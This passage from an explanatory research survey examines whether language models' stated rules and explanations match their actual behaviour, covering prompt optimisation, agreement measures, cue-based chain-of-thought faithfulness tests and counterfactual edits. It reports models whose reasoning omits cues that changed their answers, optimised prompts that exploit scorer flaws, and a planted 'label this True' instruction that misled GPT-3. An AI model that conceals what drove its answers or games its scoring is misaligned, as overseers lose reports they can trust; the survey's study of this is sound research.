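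### How a capable executor rescues a bad rule

Execution accuracy assumes that the executor follows the rule as written, but a capable model often gives the intended answer even when the rule is wrong. In the tests by Honovich and colleagues, the faulty rule "Add 's' to the end of each word" made up 24 per cent of InstructGPT's instructions for plurals. Given "life", the executor should have written "lifes", but it wrote "lives". It evidently treated the instruction as a hint to form plurals and relied on its training to do so, so the false rule was scored as correct for that word. A program that added an "s" would have written "lifes" and exposed the error.

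Even an unrelated instruction can score well if it happens to prompt the right behaviour. One of GPT-3's instructions for the passive task was "The friend wrote the following output:", which often led the executor to rephrase the sentence in the passive. GPT-3's instructions therefore had higher execution accuracy on this task than InstructGPT's, even though InstructGPT's described part of the change. Zhou and colleagues later found that "read the input sentence" scored 64 per cent on the same task.

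Better executors make this problem worse, because they need less help. Chen and colleagues had models write instructions from three questions and a short description of the task, without any correct answers, so nothing in the instructions could have come from labels. On a set of 23 reasoning and language tasks, GPT-4o scored 87.7 per cent with these instructions and 84.1 per cent with only the short description and a prompt to reason step by step. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 91.3 and 88.9 per cent respectively. Had the instructions come from labelled examples, scores near 90 per cent would have looked like strong evidence that the models had found the rules, even though they scored nearly as well without the instructions.

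A useful baseline is therefore the executor's score with no rule, or with a wrong one. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 28.4 per cent on a set of arithmetic tasks with no instruction and 76.0 per cent with the correct one, so a good description could raise the score considerably. They also completed the sentence "Return the ___ of the inputs" with different operations, and found that the larger models were accurate only when the word matched the task. Under those conditions, a high score is some evidence that the rule is correct.

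A weak executor can cause the opposite error by failing to carry out a correct rule. Tan and colleagues gave the same strategies, written by an 8-billion-parameter model, to three executors. The share of correct answers was 14.6 per cent with the smallest, 20.9 per cent with the middle one and 17.7 per cent with the largest. These differences came entirely from the executors, and larger executors didn't always do better. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't fully separate a bad strategy from poor execution. Giving the same executor a rule known to be correct would help to tell the two apart.

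### Searching for the instruction that scores best

A program can compute execution accuracy, so it can also search for the instruction that scores highest. Zhou and colleagues introduced this method as Automatic Prompt Engineer. A model proposes a set of instructions, usually 50, from a few examples. The program tests each on a subset of the training data, discards the weakest, tests the rest on more data and returns the best. The model can also write variations on the leading candidates for another round of testing, although this added little. On the 24 instruction-induction tasks, the selected instructions matched or beat those people had written.

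Execution accuracy does not measure whether r is true, so if a false instruction produces more correct outputs than the accurate one, the search will rank the false one higher. In the rhyming task, a plain instruction to write a rhyming word scored 55 per cent, while one to return the input with its first letter capitalised scored 100 per cent, because the scorer accepted any word that rhymed with the input, including the input itself. Four of the five best instructions told the model to repeat the input in some form. When Zhou and colleagues added examples of real rhymes to the prompt, the accuracy of one of these instructions fell to 3 per cent, because the examples conflicted with it.

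Using a model as judge doesn't prevent this. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues searched for instructions that would make InstructGPT answer trick questions more truthfully, as scored by a model trained to judge truthfulness. One of the best instructions was to answer each question or state "no comment". The judge rated 92 per cent of the resulting answers as true, but only 28 per cent as informative.

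A search can also select instructions that contain labelled examples instead of a rule. When GPT-3 wrote instructions for its own use, the best one for classifying film reviews began "describe your reaction to the movie" and then included several reviews with their labels. It scored 91 per cent, even though it makes no sense as a description of the task. Such instructions often depend on which model follows them. Those selected for InstructGPT worked much less well with GPT-3, and vice versa.

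Singh and colleagues developed iPrompt at about the same time, but their aim was to describe data in words people could read. A language model proposes short descriptions, and the program ranks them by how probable they make the correct outputs. It then cuts the best ones off at a random point and has the model write new endings, so "Combine the numbers" might become "Combine both arguments". Because a language model writes every candidate, the text stays fluent. An older method, AutoPrompt, produced text that was hard to read because it replaced individual words wherever that improved the score. iPrompt's top description passed the keyword check on 60 per cent of the arithmetic tasks, compared with 13 per cent for AutoPrompt. On tasks from the instruction-induction set, it passed only 28 per cent of the time.

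Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) observe the same trade-off between effectiveness and readability in *BayesPrompt*. They find that searching for the prompt that best predicts an answer consistently yields unintelligible strings, and they attribute this to the problem being ill-posed. Their solution is to sample prompts that are both effective and readable.

Many current systems improve a prompt by studying its failures. In *GEPA* (2025), by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, a model reads a record of what happened on a few cases, diagnoses the errors and rewrites the prompt. The program keeps the new version if it scores better. It further develops prompts that do best on at least one case, even if they aren't the best overall. One prompt, for a system that searches for documents in two stages, began as a single line naming its inputs and output. The optimised version fills most of a page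 and is closer to a training manual than to a statement of a rule. For example, it advises looking for facts about a wider region when the first document covers only a small parish.

Such prompts can also contain details of the cases used to develop them. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA with GPT-5.5 writing the revisions, and the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. The additions were lessons named after individual tasks, with details that appeared to come straight from those tasks. To prevent this, *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) instructs its optimising model never to put test inputs or expected outputs into the prompt, and to check for them before saving it.

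Even a general, readable prompt can misdescribe the behaviour that makes it effective. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tested GEPA and two other optimisers on questions that required several steps of reasoning. The prompts told the model to output only a JSON object, a standard data format. Before optimisation, 3 per cent of outputs opened with visible reasoning instead. Afterwards, between 26 and 62 per cent did, depending on the optimiser, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 19 per cent to between 55 and 64 per cent. The higher scores came with behaviour that a reader of the prompt would not have expected.

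Some researchers try to make optimised prompts easier to interpret. *Promptimizer* (2025), a tool for filtering online content, groups the prompt's mistakes by cause and allows only edits that add or change a criterion for including or excluding a post. Users then review the proposed changes. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a model removes parts of a finished prompt and tests what remains, to find versions that are shorter, score higher or both. Many instructions had no effect on the score. The shortened prompts still contained instructions that exploited flaws in the scoring, much as the instruction to capitalise a word had done for rhymes. A reviewer could find these instructions more easily with less text around them.

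## Testing a stated rule against the model's own labels

Execution accuracy does not depend on the labels the model gave when it worked from the examples, so a rule can score well and still predict the model's behaviour poorly. To measure behavioural faithfulness, an experimenter has to compare the stated rule with those labels.

### Measuring agreement

The experimenter first shows the model the labelled examples and asks for the rule. Then, in separate calls with the same examples, the model labels new inputs without any request for a rule. It labels one input per call, so that neither the stated rule nor an earlier label can influence the next one. The experimenter applies the stated rule to the same inputs, preferably with a program, and counts how often it gives the label that the model gave. For a stated rule r and N inputs, the agreement is

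A(r) = (1/N) Σ [r(xₙ) = ℓ(xₙ)]

where r(xₙ) is the label that follows from the rule for input xₙ, and ℓ(xₙ) is the model's own label. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Correct labels do not appear in the formula, so a wrong rule can score 100 per cent if the model makes the same mistakes. The last step is to compute the same figure on diagnostic inputs alone.

Suppose the intended rule for the 27 objects is again "if it is a circle, it is blue". A model labels 26 of the objects correctly and states the rule "it is not a circle". How often the stated rule matches the model's labels depends on which object the model mislabels.

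| Rule and objects compared with the model's labels | The error is a blue circle | The error is a triangle |
|---|---|---|
| "It is not a circle", all 27 objects | 25/27 (93%) | 23/27 (85%) |
| "It is not a circle", three blue circles | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| Intended rule, all 27 objects | 26/27 (96%) | 26/27 (96%) |
| Intended rule, three blue circles | 2/3 | 3/3 |

A mistake on a blue circle raises the agreement between the stated rule and the model's labels, because both then give False, while a mistake on a triangle lowers it, because the stated rule gives True. In both cases, the stated rule matches the model's labels fairly well across all 27 objects but poorly on the three blue circles, which are the diagnostic inputs here. The intended rule predicts the model's labels better than the stated rule does.

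Some of the agreement would occur with almost any rule. The model labels 20 of the objects True in this example, so the trivial rule "every object counts" would match its labels 74 per cent of the time, which is the baseline for judging the 93 per cent.

Random variation limits how closely a stated rule can match the model's labels, much as an executor's mistakes limit execution accuracy. Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so a model may label the same object differently on a second attempt. Having the model label each input several times reveals this limit. Repetition matters most for diagnostic inputs, because with only three of them, a single stray label shifts the score by 33 points.

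If the model states the intended rule, the stated and intended rules give every input the same label. The experimenter then needs inputs that distinguish the stated rule from other plausible ones, as the tortoise string distinguished "contains the word 'lizard'" from "names an animal". The experimenter also needs to score inputs that appeared among the examples separately, because the model can copy their labels from the prompt.

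### Rules about strings of words

The lizard rule comes from ArticulateRules, a dataset that Sherburn and colleagues built to test whether models can state the rules that their labels follow. They completed most of the work by June 2023, so the models are old. They looked for rules that a model applied accurately enough for the intended rule to stand in for the model's labels, then checked whether the model stated that rule. They did not compute agreement directly.

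The dataset has 29 types of rule and 15 kinds of adversarial change, used as diagnostic inputs. The rules include "contains the word W", "repeats the word W and contains a digit" and "words are in alphabetical order". For a rule about the word "dog", a change might replace it with "canine", split it into "d og", alter its capitals or put asterisks around it. The labelled examples don't show whether capitals matter unless they include "DOG". Another change replaces the whole string with an instruction to label it True, which misled GPT-3 about 93 per cent of the time, more than any other change.

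Each prompt in the main test contained 64 labelled strings, half of them with adversarial changes. To test out-of-distribution labelling, the researchers altered the new string in a way that none of the examples had used. For each model, they reported averages over the three rule types for which it labelled ordinary strings most accurately.

| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Choosing between two rules | Stating the rule freely |
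|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (a smaller GPT-3) | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3 | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

GPT-3 labelled nearly as well as GPT-4 but could rarely state the rule. When asked to choose the rule from two options, it did no better than guessing. Two smaller versions of GPT-3 never stated a rule correctly. The researchers acknowledge that part of the difference may come from GPT-4's training to follow instructions, which these versions of GPT-3 lacked. InstructGPT also had this training, unlike GPT-3, in the earlier tests by Honovich and colleagues.

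These figures cover only the three rule types, out of 29, that each model labelled best. GPT-4's success rate over all 29 could therefore be much lower than 72 per cent. The best three differed from model to model, so the table does not compare the models on the same rules. Picking the top three also tends to inflate the scores for ordinary strings, because some high scores will have been due to luck.

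A model might have labelled by a rule of its own and described that rule accurately. To check for this, the researchers read 200 of the 480 free answers, including all 120 from GPT-3 and GPT-4. They found no such case, because every answer they read either matched the intended rule or contradicted some of the examples in the prompt.

An answer that contradicts a few examples may still predict most of the model's labels, as "it is not a circle" does. One version of GPT-3, asked about strings that contained "bat" at least three times, answered in effect that they repeated the word. That rule is wrong only for strings with exactly two occurrences of "bat". Sherburn and colleagues scored such an answer as a failure, just like an answer unrelated to the labels, whereas an agreement score would have distinguished the two.

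### Training GPT-3 to follow the rules

With 32 ordinary examples in the prompt, GPT-3 labelled more than 90 per cent of ordinary strings correctly for only five of the 29 rule types. Rewording the prompt, adding examples and showing worked reasoning did not help much. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model in stages so they would know more precisely which rules its labels followed.

| Step | What the researchers did | Result |
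|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained GPT-3 on 300 labelling problems with ordinary strings | Above 90% for 20 of 29 rule types; they kept ten of the best |
| 2 | Trained it on 500 problems with altered strings | Above 90% on both kinds of string for all ten |
| 3 | Asked it to state the rule | 0% for all ten |
| 4 | Trained it on 500 correct explanations of nine rule types and tested it on the tenth | 40%, 15% and 5% for three types; 0% for the other seven |

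The gain from training on explanations was small, and even smaller than it looks. Each rule type had 20 test problems, so 5 per cent is a single answer. GPT-4 scored the answers, and was wrong about one time in 20 when checked against human judgements. The 40 per cent score was for strings that contain two particular words in alphabetical order. Many of the wrong answers named the right word but not the right rule. For strings ending in "sharp", for example, the model answered that they contained "sharp" and a noun.

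The fine-tuned model did somewhat better when it chose between the correct rule and one wrong one. Before any training on this task, it scored above 50 per cent for six of the ten rule types. (The paper's introduction gives five, but its detailed results list six.) But its average over the ten was 53.6 per cent, barely above guessing, because it scored only 8.3 per cent on "does not start with the word W" and 16.5 per cent on "does not contain the word W". On those two types it consistently preferred the wrong option, perhaps because of how the options were worded. Training on correct choices for other rule types raised the average to 79.4 per cent. The model then scored above 50 per cent on nine types, above 90 on four and above 95 on two.

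GPT-3 may have learned the rules without being able to report them, but there are at least three other possible explanations for the zeros. Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning may have added little more than a simple classifier at the end of the network, which turns its final activations into True or False. Such a classifier might match the rule's labels without giving the model anything it could put into words.

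GPT-3 may also have learned something narrower than the intended rules. The researchers repeated step 2 with one kind of alteration left out, then tested the model on that kind. Its accuracy exceeded 90 per cent for all ten rule types when the missing kind was the planted instruction, but for only six when it was extra spaces and three when it was asterisks and similar formatting. So the intended rule did not fully describe how the model would label unfamiliar strings. Even so, an accurate statement of whatever the model had learned would have counted as correct, and the researchers found none in the hundreds of answers they read. The third possibility is that the model had become worse at writing sentences of any kind because it had just been through 800 problems with one-word answers.

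*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* reports that newer models have similar difficulties after this sort of training. The researchers trained models to sort lists, look up values in tables, play a grid game and solve chess puzzles without writing out any steps. They then asked the models to justify a move and, in a separate conversation, to explain the rules of the task. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had access to the true rules, judged the explanations, and the models generally did poorly. The researchers expect different results from larger, more recent models and from tasks the model was not directly trained on. Picking up a rule from examples in a prompt is usually such a task.

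### When the model writes the rule before the labels

Loo and colleagues used their 27 objects to measure how well GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules, testing the model as it was in April 2024. After seeing the correct labels for each group of objects, GPT-4 stated a rule and labelled the next group in the same reply. The researchers then compared those labels with the ones the rule implied.

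| Measure | Rules about an object's own features | Rules comparing an object with its group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the stated rule with GPT-4's labels | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Fit of the stated rule to the labels already shown | 90.1% | 76.6% |
| Final rule equivalent to the intended one | 44.1% | 0% |
| Correct labels in the last quarter, rule requested | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Correct labels in the last quarter, no rule requested | 98.7% | 73.7% |

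The first two figures in the right-hand column come from 16 of the 78 rules that compare an object with its group. None of GPT-4's final rules for these 78 compared objects with each other, although the prompt mentioned that the rule might do so. GPT-4 combined features instead, as in "large and (blue or yellow)" for "larger than a blue object". Its labels still almost always matched the rule it had stated, whether or not that rule was right.

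Loo and colleagues infer from this high agreement that the stated rules and the labels "stem from a common representation". They call this the most parsimonious interpretation and point out that nothing guaranteed such close agreement. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 read the rule it had just written and applied it. In that case, any model that follows instructions well would score highly, even if its rule had nothing to do with how it would otherwise have labelled the objects.

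The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. When GPT-4 was not asked for a rule, 98.7 per cent of its late labels were correct for rules about an object's own features. Its stated rules gave the correct label to only 90.1 per cent of the objects it had already seen. If both figures applied to the same objects, the stated rules could match those late labels at most 91.4 per cent of the time, and only if every labelling error fell on an object that the stated rule also got wrong. The 90.1 per cent is an average over whole lists of objects, including early rules based on little evidence, so the true limit could be somewhat higher or lower. But the calculation suggests that 96.3 per cent overstates how well the stated rules describe GPT-4's ordinary labelling.

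The fall from 98.7 to 93.4 per cent also shows that the two runs produced different labels, but it doesn't prove that writing the rule caused the difference. In March 2025, Loo and colleagues queried GPT-4 again with a reworded prompt that also asked for the rule first, and 98.7 per cent of the late labels were correct. They believe OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. The new wording may have contributed too.

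The level of agreement between a stated rule and a model's labels is weak evidence of how the labels were produced. The statistical model that Loo and colleagues used for comparison is designed to label objects by weighing explicit logical rules, yet it scored lower than GPT-4. Its most probable rule agreed with its labels only 90.2 per cent of the time, because the model includes some deliberate randomness.

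Asking for the rule and the labels in separate calls would give a fairer test. For "if it is a circle, it is blue", GPT-4 ended with the rule "rectangle or triangle", which is wrong only about blue circles. If it also labelled blue circles False when not asked for a rule, the stated rule would describe its mistake well. If it labelled them True, its labels must have depended on something the stated rule left out. A second test would keep the single reply but insert a different rule before the labels. If the labels followed the inserted rule as closely as they followed GPT-4's own, the model could simply be reading the rule in the reply and applying it. Finding out whether the stated rule and the labels given without one share an internal source would require causal tests inside the model.

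### Patterns that explanations leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. This explanation can omit a pattern in the examples that affects the answer, as Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples whose answer was always "A". These examples fit both "choose the correct answer" and "choose A", and a question whose correct answer is C separates the two rules. The pattern swayed the models towards A, but in their written reasoning they gave other grounds for their choice and did not mention the pattern.

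This test does not require the model to state a full rule. The experimenter adds a cue, such as a pattern in the examples or someone's opinion, and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions that the cue influenced its answer. The experimenter counts only answers that switch to the cued option, since the cue may not have influenced the others.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used seven kinds of cue to compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. One cue was a rule that the models had to infer from examples. A black square marked the right answer to several easy questions, and then marked an option, often a wrong one, in the question being tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged the square in 3 per cent of the answers that it switched to the marked option, the highest rate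 among the ordinary models. The rates for the three reasoning models were 17 per cent for one from Qwen, 25 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 35 per cent for one from Google's Gemini family.

The same three models acknowledged a cue more often when the prompt stated it outright. When a prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, the models acknowledged the professor's influence in 47 to 68 per cent of switched answers. The difference may not come from having to infer the rule, because a professor's opinion is a more respectable reason for an answer than a black square.

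There was a similar gap when models copied a wrong answer from an example. Chua and Evans put a question in the prompt with the wrong answer, warned that some labels might be wrong, and then asked the same question again. When the Gemini reasoning model switched to the wrong answer, it acknowledged the example's influence 49 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the best non-reasoning model. When a user instead replied that an answer seemed wrong and asked "Are you sure?", all the models changed answers but almost never attributed the change to the user.

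Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the cue. Models changed their answers roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the time when a cue was present, but they also changed them 1 to 5 per cent of the time through randomness or small differences in the prompt. Where the rate with a cue was close to 10 per cent, chance could account for a noticeable share of the switches. A model that does not mention the cue in those cases has left nothing out, so the measured rates of mentioning the cue are probably a little too low.

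*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the method to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash, from ByteDance) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of hint, and was as low as 35.5 per cent for one of the six.

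These percentages depend on who or what decides whether a passage acknowledges a hint. In related work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 changed answers and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models or studies therefore mean little.

Experimenters who read only a model's final answer will usually not learn that the hint mattered. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but in only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but it may be that final answers usually give only the case for the chosen option and leave out most of the working, including the hint.

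Developers could train a model to mention such cues, but it might learn to mention only the ones used in training. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which studies this kind of training, therefore reserves some cues for testing. It also includes cues that push a model away from an option, such as a comment that marks an answer as incorrect.

The method is harder to apply to the strongest models of 2026. Some have largely stopped following the standard cues, which leaves few switched answers to examine. Many also show users only a summary of their reasoning, and the summary may omit an acknowledgement of the cue that appeared in the full reasoning.

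### Editing one feature at a time

Adding a cue works only if the experimenter already suspects what might influence the model. A more general method is to change only one feature of an input and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Researchers call the altered input a counterfactual. Suppose a model labels all 27 objects by the intended rule, "if it is a circle, it is blue", but states its rule as "it is not a circle". The table starts from a small blue circle and changes one feature at a time.

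| Object | Model's label | Label under "it is not a circle" |
|---|---|---|
| Small blue circle | True | False |
| Small **green** circle | False | False |
| Small blue **triangle** | True | True |
| **Large** blue circle | True | False |

For this object, the stated rule is wrong about both colour and shape. Changing the colour changes the model's label, although the rule doesn't mention colour, and changing the shape doesn't change the label, although the rule implies that it should. The agreement measure would show that something was wrong with the rule, but the edits show that the missing feature is colour.

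*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to questions in ordinary English. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same. The model now chose the older candidate, who had become the woman, 70 per cent of the time. If gender had been irrelevant, it would still have preferred the younger candidate.

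To do this on a larger scale, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version from the model under test. The causal effect of a concept C in a question x is

CE(x, C) = average over new values c′ of D(P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x))

Here P(Y | x) is the share of the time the model gives each possible answer Y. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A second number, EE(x, C), is the share of the model's explanations that imply that C influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question. It is close to 1 if the explanations most often cite the concepts that influence the answer most,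 and negative if they tend to cite those that influence it least.

A question may contain only a few concepts, which makes its correlation unreliable. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that pools information across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size within a dataset. They tested three language models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

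| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The oldest model scored highest on both sets, but the uncertainty is too large to rank the three models with confidence. On the social bias questions, for example, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three.

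The individual questions are more informative than the averages. One described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. All the models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models frequently chose the man who had asked for help, though his actions were just as ambiguous as before. The information about wealth had evidently contributed to their refusal to choose, perhaps because of safety training, but their explanations did not mention it.

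In a medical question about a teenager who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations cited her vital signs every time and her refusal of treatment 96 per cent of the time. Removing these details had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10 on the model's answer. Removing her mental state on arrival had an effect of 0.32, but no explanation cited it. A doctor who relied on the explanations would have been misled about which facts the answer depended on.

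Matton and colleagues note that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when it rewrote questions, and that their method can fail when two concepts are closely related. The method is also limited for testing stated rules, because the score depends on which concepts an explanation cites, not on the effects it describes. "If it is a circle, it is blue" and "if it is blue, it is a circle" both cite shape and colour, so they would receive the same score, even though they give different labels to 12 of the 27 objects. Testing a stated rule therefore requires the agreement test as well.

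Another test is to ask the model to edit an example so that its own answer changes. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues judged such edits by whether they changed the model's answer and whether they altered no more than necessary. For example, turning a small green circle into a large blue triangle would change its label from False to True, but wouldn't show which feature made the difference. Changing only the colour, to make a small blue circle, would show that colour did. The models' edits typically changed their answers, but Mayne and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably provide counterfactuals for their own behaviour that are good by both standards.

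## When answers are right and the stated rule is not

When the rule a model states fails to predict its labels, it is unclear how the model produced them. It may be using another rule, or no general rule at all. Psychologists faced the same problem when studying people, long before language models existed.

### People who know more than they can explain

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber began studying how people learn artificial grammars, sets of rules for generating strings of letters. Participants memorise some of the strings without knowing that a grammar produced them, then judge whether new strings are of the same kind. One widely used grammar, given in the reference chapter *Implicit Learning* (2008), allows MTTV but not MXVT. People usually judge better than chance, but many either can't explain their choices or give reasons that can't have guided them.

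Reber and Lewis set a harder task in 1977. Participants studied some of a grammar's strings, then rearranged scrambled letters into new grammatical ones. They did this better than they could explain. The frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs in their solutions were closer to those in the full set of strings the grammar can produce than to those in the strings they had studied. Reber later relied heavily on this result to argue that people had learned the grammar in an abstract form.

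Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992), in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*, dispute that inference. One problem is that a person can do well on such tests just by noticing which letters tend to follow one another. For example, if the pair MX never appeared in the studied strings, a person can reject MXVT because it contains that pair.

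A gap between good answers and poor explanations has at least three possible causes. People may use the intended rule without being able to state it, as Reber believed. They may use a different rule, such as one about letter pairs, in which case stating the grammar would not correctly explain their answers. Or they may use no general rule and compare each new string with the ones they remember.

### Artificial languages for language models

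*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models that are now well out of date, on text versions of three experiments of this kind. Each experiment ended with questions about what the model had noticed.

The first experiment used nine invented nouns. Some took the regular plural ending "-ka", and each of the others had its own ending. The models then had to supply plurals for six new nouns.

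| | Adults | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used "-ka" for new nouns, after five regular nouns | 65% | 75.6% | 41.7% |
| Used "-ka" for new nouns, after three regular nouns | 51.7% | 56.7% | 5.0% |
| Named "-ka" as the regular ending, after five regular nouns | – | 10 of 15 runs | 0 of 15 runs |
| Named "-ka" as the regular ending, after three regular nouns | – | 7 of 15 runs | 0 of 15 runs |

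After five regular nouns, GPT-4o's examples included five different endings, so choosing among them at random would have given "-ka" 20 per cent of the time. GPT-4o used "-ka" about twice that often, but no run correctly named it as the regular ending. Some runs were partly right, listing both "-ka" and "-po" as regular.

In the second experiment, every sentence had two phrases, each made of a short marker word and a content word. Each marker went with only one group of content words. The models saw 24 correct sentences and judged 96 others. GPT-4o accepted about 60 per cent of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones, including those whose only fault was a marker with the wrong kind of content word. But when asked about the patterns, it never identified which markers went with which words. Its judgements therefore depended on something it did not report. This could have been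 the intended rule, but GPT-4o also failed to repair sentences with the wrong pairing, which it should have been able to do if it knew the rule. Comparing new sentences with the 24 it had seen would explain both results.

o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, and many of its runs gave an accurate reason. One explained that a correct sentence "must match one of the examples". As a description of the grammar this is wrong, but it predicts the model's labels well.

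The third experiment was closest to Reber's. The models judged strings from two letter grammars and were told after each judgement whether it was right. Both models improved with practice and did better on the simpler grammar. They also answered questions about the simpler grammar more accurately, so the accuracy of their reports varied with the accuracy of their judgements, as it had in people.

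In these comparisons, the questions came at the end of the conversation, so a model could work out a good explanation by rereading the examples and its own answers. Studies of people mostly avoid this weakness. The poor explanations are more informative, because GPT-4o failed to state the patterns even though all the evidence was still in its context.

### Stating a rule for lists of numbers

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, measured the gap on a larger scale, using lists of digits and rules built from five operations.

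| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Replaces a number with a sum | [x, y, z] → [x, x + y, z] |
| Copy | Repeats a number in another position | [x, y, z] → [x, x, z] |
| Map | Multiplies a number by a constant and adds another | [x, y, z] → [x, ky + b, z] |
| Pad | Fills positions with a constant | [x, y, z] → [x, c, c] |
| Swap | Exchanges numbers | [x, y, z] → [z, y, x] |

A program chose at random which positions an operation would read and which it would change, so it could produce as many rules and examples as the researchers needed. The arithmetic was easy, and the commercial models made no mistakes on a separate test of such sums.

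Each model received five examples of a rule. One prompt required it to state the rule in the table's notation, and another required it to give the output for a new list. Each test had 500 questions.

| Model | Rule, three numbers | New case, three numbers | Rule, eight numbers | New case, eight numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
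| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

With three numbers, Claude 3.5 gave the right output 79 per cent of the time but the right rule only 44 per cent of the time. Since both questions used the same sets of examples, it must have answered correctly without stating the correct rule for at least 35 per cent of the sets, or 44 per cent of its correct answers. With eight numbers, however, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B stated the rule slightly more often than they applied it correctly.

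Li and colleagues conclude that language models are "poor rule-based reasoners". One objection is that stating a rule is harder than answering one question, because the rule has to be right for every list and the answer for only one. Suppose the intended rule is [A, B, C] → [B + C, B + C, C], and a model infers that the first output is A + C. Its rule is wrong, but it gives the correct answer whenever A and B are equal, as in [4, 4, 7].

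To answer this objection, the researchers changed one example in each prompt so that it broke the rule, and measured how much accuracy fell. They reasoned that if new cases were easy to guess, accuracy on them would not depend much on the examples.

| Model and task | Before the change | After the change | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stating the rule | 0.50 | 0.13 | 74% |
| GPT-4o, answering a new case | 0.66 | 0.15 | 77% |
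| Claude 3.5, stating the rule | 0.37 | 0.07 | 81% |
| Claude 3.5, answering a new case | 0.65 | 0.22 | 66% |

The falls were similar, and the researchers infer that the two tasks are about equally difficult. The check rules out blind guessing, but it doesn't show equal difficulty, because a task can be very easy and still depend entirely on its input. Reading out the third number in a list is easy, for example, but the answer changes if that number does. These prompts also had only three examples, so altering one corrupted a third of the evidence. That would hurt a model's performance whether it was looking for a general rule or adjusting a similar example. The objection therefore stands, and the size of the gap is weak evidence of whether the models used rules.

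Another of their tests has the same problem. They added examples one at a time and found that, in most of 100 cases, a model answered a fixed question correctly before it could state the rule. This suggests that the model hadn't worked out the whole rule before answering, but it may still have applied a partly correct rule, which can be enough for one question.

### Answering from a nearby example

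Li and colleagues propose that models often answer by adjusting an example that resembles the new case. In their illustration, the intended rule is again [A, B, C] → [B + C, B + C, C], and the model has to give the output for [3, 4, 7]. One example is [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7]. The two inputs differ only in the second number, which is one higher in the new list. Adding one to the first two numbers of the example's output gives [11, 11, 7], which is correct.

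This shortcut still requires part of the rule. Copying the example's output would give [10, 10, 7], so the model has to take into account that the second number affects the first two outputs. The example alone doesn't establish this, because its first two numbers are both 3 and either could have been added to 7. The model has to learn it from another example, but it doesn't have to learn how the rule works for all lists.

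A correct answer to [3, 4, 7] is consistent with all three explanations of the gap. The model may apply the intended rule but fail to state it, it may adjust the nearby example, or it may use a different rule, such as "replace the first two numbers with the second number plus 7", which fits both lists because C is 7 in each. A new list with a different final number separates these explanations.

| How the model answers | [3, 4, 7] | [3, 4, 2] |
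|---|---|---|
| Uses the intended rule without stating it | [11, 11, 7] | [6, 6, 2] |
| Adds 7 to the second number | [11, 11, 7] | [11, 11, 2] |
| Adjusts the example [3, 3, 7] | [11, 11, 7] | Unreliable, since C differs by 5 |

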